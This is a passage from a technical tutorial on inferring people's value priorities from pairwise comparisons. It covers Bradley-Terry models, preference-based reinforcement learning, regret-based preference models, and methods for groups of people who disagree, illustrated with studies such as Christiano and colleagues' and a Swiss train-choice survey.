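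*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which can represent curved relationships and interactions, and still chooses its questions actively. This more flexible model should predict choices better when the weighted sum is wrong. But it has no single weight for each value, so the researcher learns more about the person's value system and less about their priority ordering.

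A simpler approach is to mix in some questions that do not depend on earlier answers. If every fourth pair comes from a fixed list that all respondents see, the researcher can use those answers to check the model's predictions and compare people directly. Raw percentages from the active questions are unsuitable for comparing people. Someone who chose the safer option in 60% of their questions may care less about safety than someone who did so in 50%, if the second person had to give up more to choose it. The likelihood accounts for these differences between questions and remains valid when the questions depend on earlier answers, but only if the choice model is right.

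### Choosing whom to ask

When many people have already answered, a researcher may have to decide whom to question further. Liscio proposes starting with people whose choices disagree most with their stated reasons. The data came from a 2020 consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, where 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies. Of these, 876 also explained at least one choice in writing, giving 3,229 explanations in total. The study used five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

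The method estimated each person's ranking of values in two ways. To rank values from choices, it added up the points the person gave to all policies associated with each value. To rank them from reasons, it counted how often the person mentioned each value. Other versions combined choices and reasons, and gave priority to the reasons when the two conflicted.

Two evaluators then read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to the person. They agreed on just 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made. Where they agreed, the best combined method matched their judgments 2.64 times as well as the method that used choices alone, but only slightly better than the method that used reasons alone. The result isn't a fair test of what can be learned from choices, because the initial coding associated cost-effectiveness with all six policies. The choice-based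 method therefore ranked cost-effectiveness first, or tied for first, for every participant, however they divided their points.

Software first labelled the values in people's explanations. The proposed rule then selected the people whose two rankings were furthest apart for a follow-up question about whether the labels were correct. Liscio simulated the answers with existing human labels instead of contacting the participants. The software started with labelled explanations from 10% of the people available for training, and each round added those of another 5%. The study compared the rule with choosing people at random and with choosing the explanations whose labels were most uncertain.

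The three selection methods did not differ significantly. All of them brought the software close to its best performance with about 30% of the explanations labelled, so in this case most of the saving came from labelling only a sample, and the method of choosing it added very little. With about 15% labelled, selecting people gave slightly better value rankings than selecting uncertain explanations, but the gap was too small to support a conclusion.

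The way the rule measures disagreement may explain part of this. The distance between two rankings of five values runs from 0 for identical rankings to 20 for exact opposites. A person who mentions none of the five values has a five-way tie in the ranking from reasons, which is 10 away from any ranking without ties, compared with an average distance of 8 in the data. The rule therefore tended to select people who had written very little and whose explanations gave the software little to learn from.

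## Comparing trajectories and the link to preference-based reinforcement learning

So far, every option has come with one alignment score per value. But many options unfold over time. A drive to work or a rescue operation is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and its score for each value has to come from those states and actions. If a researcher can learn how much each step contributes, they can also score trajectories that nobody has compared, and a computer can use what they learned to plan new ones.

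### From one score to a sum of rewards

The usual approach is to give every action in every state a number, its reward, and to add up the rewards. For a trajectory τ with n steps, the total is

R(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ),

where r is the reward function and sₖ and aₖ are the state and action at step k. The Bradley-Terry model then applies to the totals:

P(τ over τ′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ) − R(τ′)))).

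Fitting the model means finding the reward function whose totals make the observed answers most probable. Machine-learning papers usually describe this as minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of the log-likelihood from the section on fitting.

The researcher gives each value its own reward function. A trajectory's alignment score on a value is the sum of that value's rewards over the steps. The table splits each of the driver's two routes into three road segments, with invented rewards that add up to the scores used earlier.

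| Segment | Efficiency | Sustainability | Combined, with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -1.5 |
| City 2 | -0.8 | -1.0 | -2.6 |
| City 3 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -1.5 |
| **City total** | -1.8 | -2.0 | -5.6 |
| Highway 1 | -0.6 | -0.4 | -1.6 |
| Highway 2 | -0.9 | -0.4 | -2.2 |
| Highway 3 | -0.6 | -0.4 | -1.6 |
| **Highway total** | -2.1 | -1.2 | -5.4 |

Weighting the values in each segment and then adding the results gives the same total as adding first and then weighting. The priority weights therefore combine several reward functions into one, which standard planning software can maximise.

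When the reward is a weighted sum of measured features, such as litres of fuel and minutes, a trajectory's total reward depends only on its summed features. Fitting the weights is then logistic regression again, with the differences between the two trajectories' summed features as inputs. When nobody knows which features matter, researchers use a neural network as the reward function.

### The loop of Christiano and colleagues

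Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error so that it earns a high total reward. It needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward function from comparisons while training the policy. Three processes run at the same time:

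1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the current reward function predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the resulting behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or declares them incomparable, in which case the system drops the pair.
3. The system refits the reward function, a neural network, to all the answers so far.

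The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, the model would give a mistake on a very one-sided pair a probability near zero, so a single mistake could distort the fit. With the assumption, no answer has a predicted probability above 95%. They also trained three networks and asked about the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. This was a crude version of the scoring rules in the previous section, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

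On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, results with 5,500 answers were more mixed. The policies improved substantially on most games, but the Qbert policy never got past the first level. People typically took three to five seconds per answer. With 900 answers, given in under an hour, the researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task they had no reward function for.

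In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human comparisons outperformed one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the true reward. Passing another car is hard to learn through random exploration, but the raters favoured clips in which the car made progress towards passing, so the policy received credit earlier. The raters apparently considered what was likely to happen after a clip as well as what happened in it.

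Collecting all the answers at the start worked badly. In Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. The early clips came from an untrained player and showed too little of the game to fit the whole reward function. Learning values from trajectories carries the same risk, since a reward function fitted to clumsy rescues may be inaccurate for competent ones.

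### Later versions and language models

Researchers soon added other evidence to the loop. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues first trained the policy on human demonstrations, then treated every demonstration as preferable to the policy's own attempts. The formula for predicting answers changed less. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, still uses it but notes that it doesn't account for people's systematic biases.

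Developers of language models adopted the approach on a large scale. A person compares two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict such choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score higher. The trajectory usually has only one step, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. The sum then has one term, so the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

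Newer methods do not use a reward model. Direct preference optimization adjusts the language model itself to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Contrastive preference learning trains a policy directly on comparisons of longer trajectories. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write that training on comparisons of multi-turn conversations is, to their knowledge, not yet widespread.

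In some experiments, people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Comparisons collected for training therefore may not show what the raters themselves would choose.

### One reward or one per value

Value learning uses the trajectory model and loss from this work for a different purpose. Christiano and colleagues needed a reward function only to produce good behaviour, so they could use either of two reward functions that led to the same policy. A researcher who wants priority weights needs to distinguish between such functions, because they may imply different priorities.

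Suppose a single reward function, fitted to our driver's overall comparisons, gives the city route −5.6 and the highway −5.4. It correctly predicts that the driver will slightly favour the highway. But the same prediction would fit a driver who cares only about sustainability, with a weight of 0.25, since the 0.8 difference in sustainability also gives the highway a lead of 0.2. The reward function doesn't show which value decided the choice. More comparisons would improve its predictions on other routes, but a neural network that takes in raw images of roads still wouldn't have a part labelled "sustainability".

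With one reward function per value, the researcher can change the weights for another person. For a driver with weights of 3 and 1, the totals are −7.4 for the city and −7.5 for the highway, so this driver takes the city route. The single reward function fitted to the first driver would assign the highway a higher total and so predict the wrong route for this driver.

To get the extra information, the researcher must learn the separate reward functions, which requires single-value comparisons as well as information about overall preferences. If the values are measured features, such as fuel and time, the single-value comparisons are unnecessary. An ordinary linear reward function then has one coefficient per value, and these coefficients are the priority weights.

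### Learning the grounding from graded comparisons

In their journal article on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn one reward function per value from graded answers. For a pair of trajectories τ and τ′, and a value with alignment score A, the ideal grade is

y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, but here y measures how much better τ does by the value, not the chance that someone picks it. The highway leads by 0.8 on sustainability, so its grade against the city is 0.69. The city leads by 0.3 on efficiency, so its grade against the highway is 0.57. Taking the log-odds of these grades recovers the leads of 0.8 and 0.3, which the trade-off between the values depends on.

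Let p be the grade that the current reward function predicts for a pair. The reward function is fitted by minimising the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over all the pairs. For each pair, this is smallest when p equals y, so a perfect fit reproduces every difference in alignment score. With plain answers of 0 or 1 from error-free respondents, the loss would instead keep pushing the differences towards infinity, the problem of separation again.

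The article proves that a perfect fit recovers each trajectory's total up to one shared constant, provided that a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories. If the predicted and actual grades match for a pair, the predicted and actual differences in total match too, so the learned totals of both trajectories are off by the same amount. Any trajectory compared with either of them must also be off by that amount, and so on along the chain. Without such a chain, separate groups of trajectories can be off by different amounts.

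The shared constant is harmless because it cancels when people compare trajectories. Multiplying all the values' scores by the same positive number is also harmless, but multiplying them by different numbers can reverse an ordering, as the change of units did earlier. If raters use a narrower range of grades for sustainability, the highway's lead of 0.8 might come out as 0.4. With weights of 2 and 1, the city would then win by 0.2.

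This problem is likely in practice because the proof requires grades that follow the formula exactly. The article substitutes grades computed from ratings on a short scale, but these don't solve the problem, because a one-point difference becomes a grade of 0.73 whichever value people are rating. Whether one point of sustainability corresponds to one point of efficiency still depends on how the raters understood the scale.

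### How few trajectories could be enough

The chain condition only covers trajectories in the data, so the reward function has to generalise to score others. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the function is a weighted sum of p features, exact grades for p + 1 well-chosen trajectories determine it completely. The trajectories are well chosen if subtracting the summed features of one from those of each of the others gives p linearly independent vectors.

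The article states this for the reward function of a single value, but the same algebra works for priority weights. Take the driver's city route, the highway, and the third road from the first section, which scored −2.1 on efficiency and −1.6 on sustainability. With two values, three routes should be enough. If the driver could grade overall preferences exactly, the city would get 0.45 against the highway and 0.55 against the third road, or log-odds of about −0.2 and 0.2. This gives

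0.3w₁ − 0.8w₂ = −0.2
0.3w₁ − 0.4w₂ = 0.2

and therefore w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. Plain choices between the same routes placed the ratio of the weights only between 1.3 and 2.7.

But the result is sensitive to small errors in the grades. If the driver gives the city 0.40 instead of 0.45 against the highway, the weights become 2.7 and 1.5. Their ratio falls from 2 to 1.8, and both preferences appear stronger. With human respondents, p + 1 is the minimum number of trajectories, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect real datasets to need many more comparisons than that.

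### The firefighter and road experiments

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire, and preparing equipment. The two values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible. Unless the firefighter ends up incapacitated, evacuating people while anyone is still inside earns the full reward of 1 for proximity, but the reward for professionalism falls as the fire gets worse. Learning about a poorly known building earns 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity.

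The second simulation uses 714 segments of Shanghai's road network. The values are sustainability, measured by fuel use; comfort, measured by a discomfort score that is higher on faster roads; and efficiency, measured by travel time.

The researchers generated trajectories of up to 50 steps from policies that took a random action 80% of the time and the best action for a value otherwise. They used 10,000 comparisons for the firefighter and 7,000 for the roads. They computed the grades from the simulation's known reward functions, without noise, instead of asking people, so the experiments tested whether the algorithm can recover a grounding from perfect answers.

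To check the result, they combined the values using various sets of weights. They then tested whether the learned and true groundings put each of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories in the same order, counting near-ties as ties.

| Simulation | Values | Comparisons | Sets of weights tested | Agreement with true grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 2 | 10,000 | 6 | 98.7% to 99.5% |
| Roads | 3 | 7,000 | 10 | 100% |

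The perfect score on the roads is limited evidence for the method, because the learned reward functions were weighted sums of three features and each true reward was one of those features. The learned coefficients were also constrained to sum to 1, which fixed the scale. The firefighter test is more informative because a neural network had to learn reward rules that depend on the situation, such as whether the equipment is ready. However, the network's output range of −1 to 1 matched the range of the true rewards, which again fixed the scale in advance.

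People would need a lot of time to provide this much data. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues report, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. Their participants chose between two short clips, and grading two sequences of 50 actions surely takes longer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet run experiments with real data on sequential decisions.

### Weights learned from behaviour

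To learn the priority weights, the journal article uses inverse reinforcement learning instead of comparisons. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and computes the policy they produce. It then compares how often this policy and the observed agent take each action in each state, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. In the experiments, the algorithm received the simulated agents' full policies instead of a sample of their behaviour, which removed another source of error.

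For the firefighters, every learned weight was within 0.002 of the true one. For the roads, the learned policies chose the same routes as the agents, apart from ties, but some of the learned weights were quite wrong. The table shows the most striking case.

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weight | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |
| Average score of the agent's routes | -6.80 | -8.99 | -4.82 |
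| Average score of the learned policy's routes | -6.80 | -8.86 | -4.82 |

The small difference in comfort comes from random starting points and equally good routes. Nobody could tell a driver who ignores sustainability from one who gives it 15% of the total weight by their routes alone.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between values. In this network, roads that save time often save fuel too, so the algorithm can move weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing the best route. The combined weight of the two fell from 0.67 to about 0.60, and comfort gained the difference.

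The agents' behavior probably contributed. The simulated drivers always took their best route, which shows that it beat the alternatives but not by how much. The simulated firefighters chose at random, with better actions more likely, so the frequency of each action showed how close it came to the best one. Noise in the choices is useful for the same reason in the Bradley-Terry model.

The algorithm recovered the order of importance more accurately than the weights. It did not reverse any two values whose true weights differed in any of the ten road cases. But in the case above, efficiency's lead over comfort shrank from 0.34 to 0.04, so a little sampling error could easily have reversed their order.

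The learned and true weights agreed on 95% of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and disagreed on about 50. Overall comparisons of pairs like those 50 would show which weights are right, even if the driver would never choose either trajectory. A researcher could start with observed behaviour, then ask a few well-chosen questions to resolve what it leaves open.

### What people judge in a trajectory

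All of this assumes that people compare the summed rewards of the trajectories they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it contains no damage, yet most people would surely prefer the second.

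They propose that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Let V(s) be the highest total reward still obtainable from state s. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [R(clip) + V(end)],

which is what the person could have had at the start minus what they collected and can still get. A clip without mistakes has zero regret. The probability of preferring one clip then follows the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret in place of summed reward.

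The difference can reverse a priority ordering. Suppose our driver, with weights of 2 and 1, compares only the first segments of the two routes. The city segment has the higher summed reward, at −1.5 against −1.6 for the highway segment. But the driver knows that the congestion comes later. The best possible total from the start is −5.4. The driver can still achieve that total after entering the highway, so the highway segment has a regret of 0. Entering the city leads to a total of −5.6, so the city segment has a regret of 0.2. The driver therefore tends to prefer the highway segment.

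A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability may still give up 0.1 of efficiency for 0.1 of sustainability. A researcher who fits summed rewards to this choice would wrongly conclude that sustainability matters more to the driver, and more answers of this kind would only make that conclusion look more certain.

The problem disappears for complete routes. Knox and colleagues show that the two models give the same probabilities if both trajectories start in the same place, run until nothing more can happen, and involve no chance. The city's regret over the whole route is 0.2, which equals its shortfall in summed reward. This agreement is a good reason to show people whole trajectories when the aim is to learn priority weights.

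### Evidence from the delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with people who compared short clips of a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move also had a cost, which depended on the road surface, coins and roadblocks. The participants learned these amounts and practised driving before they answered. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

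On held-out answers, the average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These losses mean that the two models gave the actual answers typical probabilities of 54% and 57%. Regret predicted better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. More direct evidence for regret comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people still tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started.

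The regret model also learned more useful reward functions from small samples. With larger samples, both models led to near-optimal driving, but the researchers had added a second batch of pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model had produced policies worse than moving at random.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best course of action. The researchers made the game difficult enough to strain this assumption, but participants still knew all the rewards and could see the whole map. Someone comparing two firefighting clips may not know what the best response would have been. Computing regret also requires solving the planning problem again for every reward function considered, which Knox and colleagues did approximately.

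Chance further complicates the choice of preference model. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a bad decision with a good outcome. Summed reward rates the purchase highly because the ticket won. Regret, in its general form, compares each action with the best one available before the outcome is known, so it counts the purchase as a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues distinguish regret from a model that scores the change in a person's prospects, including any change due to luck. The two models agree when nothing is random. A study of how people value safety could get different answers depending on whether participants judge a reckless driver's decisions or the driver's lucky arrival.

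Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to influence which model people follow. Showing participants each clip's calculated regret or summed reward brought their answers close to the intended model, as did training them to use that model. Changing only the question had significant effects for some models in some settings. In a follow-up, participants had to apply their training to a new task, and the effect vanished for one of the models, perhaps because of fatigue. Researchers can't show the calculated values in a real study, where the rewards are unknown, but they can at least state in the question whether people should judge the decisions or the results.

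### When regret passes for reward

Training with summed rewards can still work if people judge by regret because, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, the fit then learns each action's advantage, which is how much the action loses compared with the best one available. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so a policy that maximises the sum of advantages still makes the best choices. Estimation errors can make the policy fail, for instance if a loop of steps appears to have a positive total and the policy keeps repeating it.

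Good behaviour again does not guarantee correct values. An advantage depends on which other options were available. Entering the city has an advantage of −0.2 when the highway is open, but 0 when the highway is closed, although the street's fuel use and travel time are the same in both cases. A reward function that is really an advantage function could therefore work well in the road network where people gave their answers and fail in another. It is also a poor grounding, because a route's sustainability should not depend on whether a greener one was available.

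### Length and credit for single steps

Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the zero point of a reward function. Adding 1 to the sustainability reward of every segment raises both three-segment routes by 3 and leaves the highway's lead at 0.8. But each highway segment's reward also rises from −0.4 to 0.6. A planner maximising sustainability would now make trips needlessly long, since ten highway segments score 6 and three score only 1.8.

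Comparing routes of different lengths reveals the error, because people would say the ten-segment trip is less sustainable. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing episode endings that depended on the agent's behaviour, such as a robot falling over, with a penalty. The road experiment of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoids it because the reward functions have no constant term that could shift.

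Longer trajectories can also make the model predict more consistent choices. If one trajectory leads by 0.1 per step, the predicted chance of choosing it is 73% after 10 steps and 99% after 50. People probably don't become this much more reliable as the sequences they must remember get longer. Estimating choice noise separately for each length is a simple precaution. Graded answers have a similar limit, since leads of 5 and 7 correspond to grades of 0.993 and 0.999, which no human rater could tell apart.

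Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. Very short clips were inefficient because raters needed some time to understand the situation, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

Longer trajectories make it harder to work out which steps raised or lowered the score, because an answer about whole routes depends only on their totals. If people find the city route unsustainable, its score of −2.0 could come mostly from the middle segment or equally from all three. Comparing routes that share two segments and differ in the third would settle this. Features also help, because evidence about one congested street then applies to all streets with similar traffic. Without suitable features, a flexible neural network may need thousands of comparisons to learn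 the same thing.

Some values can't be judged one step at a time. Whether a work rota is fair depends on who did the night shifts last month, so the same assignment can be fair in one history and unfair in another. Christiano and colleagues note that a reward function could take in the whole sequence of observations. It is simpler to add a running count of night shifts to the state, which makes the sum over steps valid again. The order of events can also matter. Their formula assumes that people don't care when things happen within a clip, but people may not see a rescue that begins badly and ends well as equivalent to one that begins well and ends badly. If people consistently judge whole trajectories differently when only the order of the step scores changes, the researcher should add features for timing before interpreting the weights.

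## Learning the priorities of people who disagree

People can agree about what every option does and still weigh the values differently. Their answers then contradict one another, even if each person is consistent. If a researcher fits a single set of weights to everyone's answers, those weights may not match any one person's priorities.

### What pooling does to opposite priorities

Suppose half of a population weights efficiency at 3 and sustainability at 1, and the other half weights them at 1 and 3. A researcher asks everyone about three kinds of pair and pools the answers. Each difference in the table lists efficiency first.

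| Difference between options | Efficiency half picks first option | Sustainability half picks first option | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| (1, −2) | 73% | 1% | 37% |
| (2, −1) | 99% | 27% | 63% |

A Bradley-Terry model with a weight of 0.54 on each value reproduces the last column exactly. These weights describe people who care equally about both values and choose rather carelessly, but the population contains no such people. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a single Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a ranking that everybody shares. Comparing predicted and observed percentages would not reveal the problem here, because the fit is perfect.

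Other questions would reveal the disagreement. When one option is better by 1 on both values, a difference of (1, 1), each person in this population picks it 98% of the time, but the pooled weights predict only 75%. Asking each person about the (1, −1) pair twice would also help, because they would repeat their answer 79% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were undecided.

If the efficiency group makes up 70% of the population and the three kinds of pair are equally common, the pooled weights become 0.84 and 0.37. The priority ordering is now the majority's, and you can't tell from it that 30% of people have the opposite ordering.

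Pooling doesn't give an average of people's preferences either. Suppose 60% of people score option x higher than y by 2, and 40% score y higher by 5. On average y leads by 0.8, but 53% of the pooled choices go to x, because a lead of 5 makes a choice only slightly more certain than a lead of 2. Ranking options by their average score requires knowing how strongly each person prefers one to the other, which takes repeated answers from the same people. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* notes that even platforms with huge numbers of comparisons may have few repeated answers from the same person. The average is also open to question, because the size of each person's scores depends partly on how noisy their choices are.

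### From one model per person to shared models

The obvious alternative is to fit a separate model to each person, but this takes dozens of answers per person even for two values, and more for a longer list. Suppose someone with weights of 2 and 1 answers nine questions about (1, −1) pairs. About 7% of the time, most of their answers will imply the wrong order for the two values. Someone with weights of 3 and 1 will give the same answer all nine times in about a third of cases, in which case maximum likelihood has no finite estimate. In the worked example in the section on fitting, 200 answers still left the first value's share of the total weight anywhere between 63% and 74%.

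A hierarchical model reduces this number by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, whose mean and spread the researcher estimates from everybody's answers. Each person's estimate then falls between their own data and the population mean. For a single quantity, such as the efficiency weight minus the sustainability weight, it is approximately

(τ² × own estimate + s² × population mean) / (τ² + s²),

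where τ is the standard deviation of the quantity across people and s is the standard error of the person's own estimate. If the population mean is 0.5, τ is 1, and somebody's own answers give 2 with a standard error of 1, the model puts this person at 1.25. With more answers and a standard error of 0.4, it would put them at 1.8.

Even one or two answers per person are useful in such a model, as long as enough people answer several questions to show how much people differ. The risk is that a bell curve may not fit the population. In the population with two opposite halves, the difference between the weights is 2 for one half and −2 for the other, so the mean is 0 and τ is 2. If someone's own answers give 2, again with a standard error of 1, the model estimates 1.6. This moves them a little towards 0, where there is nobody.

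*Preference Completion* (2015) shares information differently, by assuming that everyone's scores are weighted sums of the same few hidden features. For 1,000 people, 100 options and three features, its formula requires about 160 comparisons per person, against about 1,400 if each person had a separate model. Both figures leave out constant factors, so only their rough ratio is meaningful. The method can predict choices well without revealing priorities, because the hidden features aren't labeled as values and different sets of features can produce the same scores. A researcher who already has a grounding knows the features and only needs to estimate the weights.

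People may also fall into a few groups, each with its own weights. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) counts how often each person picked each option, minus how often they rejected it, and groups people with similar counts. It then estimates one set of Bradley-Terry scores per group. It cannot place anyone who has not answered at least one question. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons it needs per group is proportional to the number of groups times the number of people or options, whichever is larger.

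In the example with opposite halves, one answer to a (1, −1) question would place 88% of people in the correct group, three answers would place 96%, and nine would place 99.8%. But if a researcher sorts people by a single answer and then fits weights to the same answers, everyone in a group will agree perfectly. With so few answers per person, some of this agreement comes from the sorting.

### Bradley-Terry trees and the European Values Study

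Researchers can also define the groups by known traits, such as age or income. In the past they usually had to pick the groups in advance or specify how each trait affects the scores. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, by Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, presents a method called the Bradley-Terry tree, which chooses the groups from the data instead.

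1. Fit one Bradley-Terry model to everybody.
2. Test, for each trait, whether the scores change systematically with it.
3. If they do, split the sample on the trait with the strongest evidence of change, at the point that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat within each part until no test is significant.

The result reads like a set of rules. For example, people born before a certain year who left school early might have one ranking, and everyone else might have another.

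psychotree, a package for the statistics language R, implements the method. One of its example datasets, psychotree's *European Values Study*, contains 3,584 respondents from 32 countries, surveyed in 1999. The questionnaire asked which of four goals their country should put first and which second: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices, or protecting freedom of speech. Someone who picks order and then prices has implicitly ranked order above the other three goals and prices above the remaining two. Two answers therefore give five of the six possible pairs, and only the order of the bottom two is unknown.

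Nobody in this survey compared two goals directly. Deriving the five pairs from the two answers assumes that people's preferences are transitive (someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c), so the data cannot be used to test that assumption.

The example tree may split on gender, year of birth, age at the end of education, marital status, employment, income and country group, and each split must be significant at the 1% level. Another researcher had already grouped the countries by how "postmaterialist" their people were, that is, how far they favour goals like free speech over order and stable prices. A split on country group would therefore partly recover a grouping based on the same kind of priority.

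A tree needs very few answers per person and can predict the priorities of somebody who has answered no questions. However, it needs many people in every final group and finds only disagreements that correlate with a recorded trait. If the two opposite halves of our population had the same ages, incomes and countries, the tree would never split and would return the pooled weights.

| Approach | Answers needed per person | Main risk |
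|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | One or fewer | Describes nobody when people disagree |
| One model per person | Dozens or more | Noisy or infinite weights |
| Hierarchical model | A few, with several from some people | Pulls unusual people towards the average |
| Groups found from answers | At least one, preferably several | Finds groups in noise |
| Bradley-Terry tree | One or a few, plus traits | Misses disagreement unrelated to the traits |

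### Swiss train passengers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) looked for groups among the 388 people in a Swiss survey. Each person chose between two train routes nine times, making 3,492 choices in total. The survey described each route by its travel time, cost, number of changes, and headway (the time between trains). The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

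The passengers supplied only the overall comparisons. The researchers constructed the single-value comparisons, treating the faster route as better on time efficiency and the cheaper route as better on cost efficiency. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. When neither route had both, which happened in 28% of cases, they let the model score comfort freely.

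The model consists of one grounding for everyone, learned by neural networks from the four features, and one set of weights per group. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each person to the group whose weights currently reproduce the most of that person's choices.
2. With the assignments fixed, adjust each group's weights to fit its members' choices, and adjust the shared grounding to fit both the choices and the single-value comparisons.

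The second step also favours solutions in which the groups' predictions differ. If the grounding starts to contradict the single-value comparisons, the algorithm increases the penalty for contradicting them until the grounding fits them again. Alternating between two steps in this way, known as expectation-maximisation, can get stuck in an arrangement that neither step improves. The algorithm therefore keeps several arrangements in memory, occasionally adds or removes a group or perturbs the weights at random, and continues from the better results.

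The paper's supplement shows that learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards can fail. Suppose two options score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a person prefers the first to the second and the second to a third. If the third scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit these preferences. If it scores (0.3, 0.7), no weights fit, because preferring the first option to the second requires a larger weight on the first value, while preferring the second to the third requires a larger weight on the second. Both groundings rank the three options identically on each value, so single-value comparisons cannot distinguish them. On the train data, learning in two stages reproduced 75.0% of choices with one group, compared with 80.7% for joint learning. The drawback of joint learning is that people's choices can change what a value means in the model.

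To choose the number of groups, the researchers divided the share of choices on which the two most similar groups disagree by the share of choices that the model fails to reproduce. The ratio is high when the groups are distinct and fit their members well. The researchers ran the algorithm ten times for each maximum of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 12 groups, and it always used the maximum. Two groups had the best ratio but reproduced only 81.5% of choices, hardly more than a single group, so the researchers used their judgment and chose three groups, which reproduced 84.5%.

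| | People | Time | Cost | Comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single group | 388 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Comfort group | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time group | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost group | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The figures for the three groups are averages over the ten runs. The improvement from 80.7% to 84.5% amounts to one more correctly reproduced choice for every three people.

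The best evidence that the groups are real comes from information the algorithm did not use. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the sample. People in the cost group also had lower incomes and were less likely to have a car available. These patterns are plausible, but the finding about shoppers is based on about six people. And a business traveller whose employer buys the ticket may care about cost as much as anyone when paying for a holiday.

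The percentages of choices reproduced are harder to interpret, because the algorithm was scored on the same choices it had used to group people. Suppose people answered all nine questions by tossing a coin, and an algorithm then placed each person in whichever of two exactly opposite groups fitted better. The groups would appear to reproduce 64% of the answers, even though no method can predict a coin toss better than half the time. The paper describes no test on choices left out of the fit, which could have been done by setting aside two of each person's nine choices.

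Another result in the supplement makes such a test more important. The researchers fitted a single reward function to everyone's choices without requiring it to respect the three values, and it reproduced 96.4% of those choices. They conclude that people's preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. If so, the travellers may disagree less than the three groups suggest, because one function for everyone did better than three sets of weights. But each person judged different pairs of routes, so a flexible network could also have memorised many of the answers.

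The large weights on comfort are doubtful too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that they result from the model's freedom to score comfort in the 28% of unsettled cases. The comfort network's inputs included travel time and cost as well as changes and headway, so its "comfort" score may partly measure how attractive a route was overall.

### Groups with their own policies

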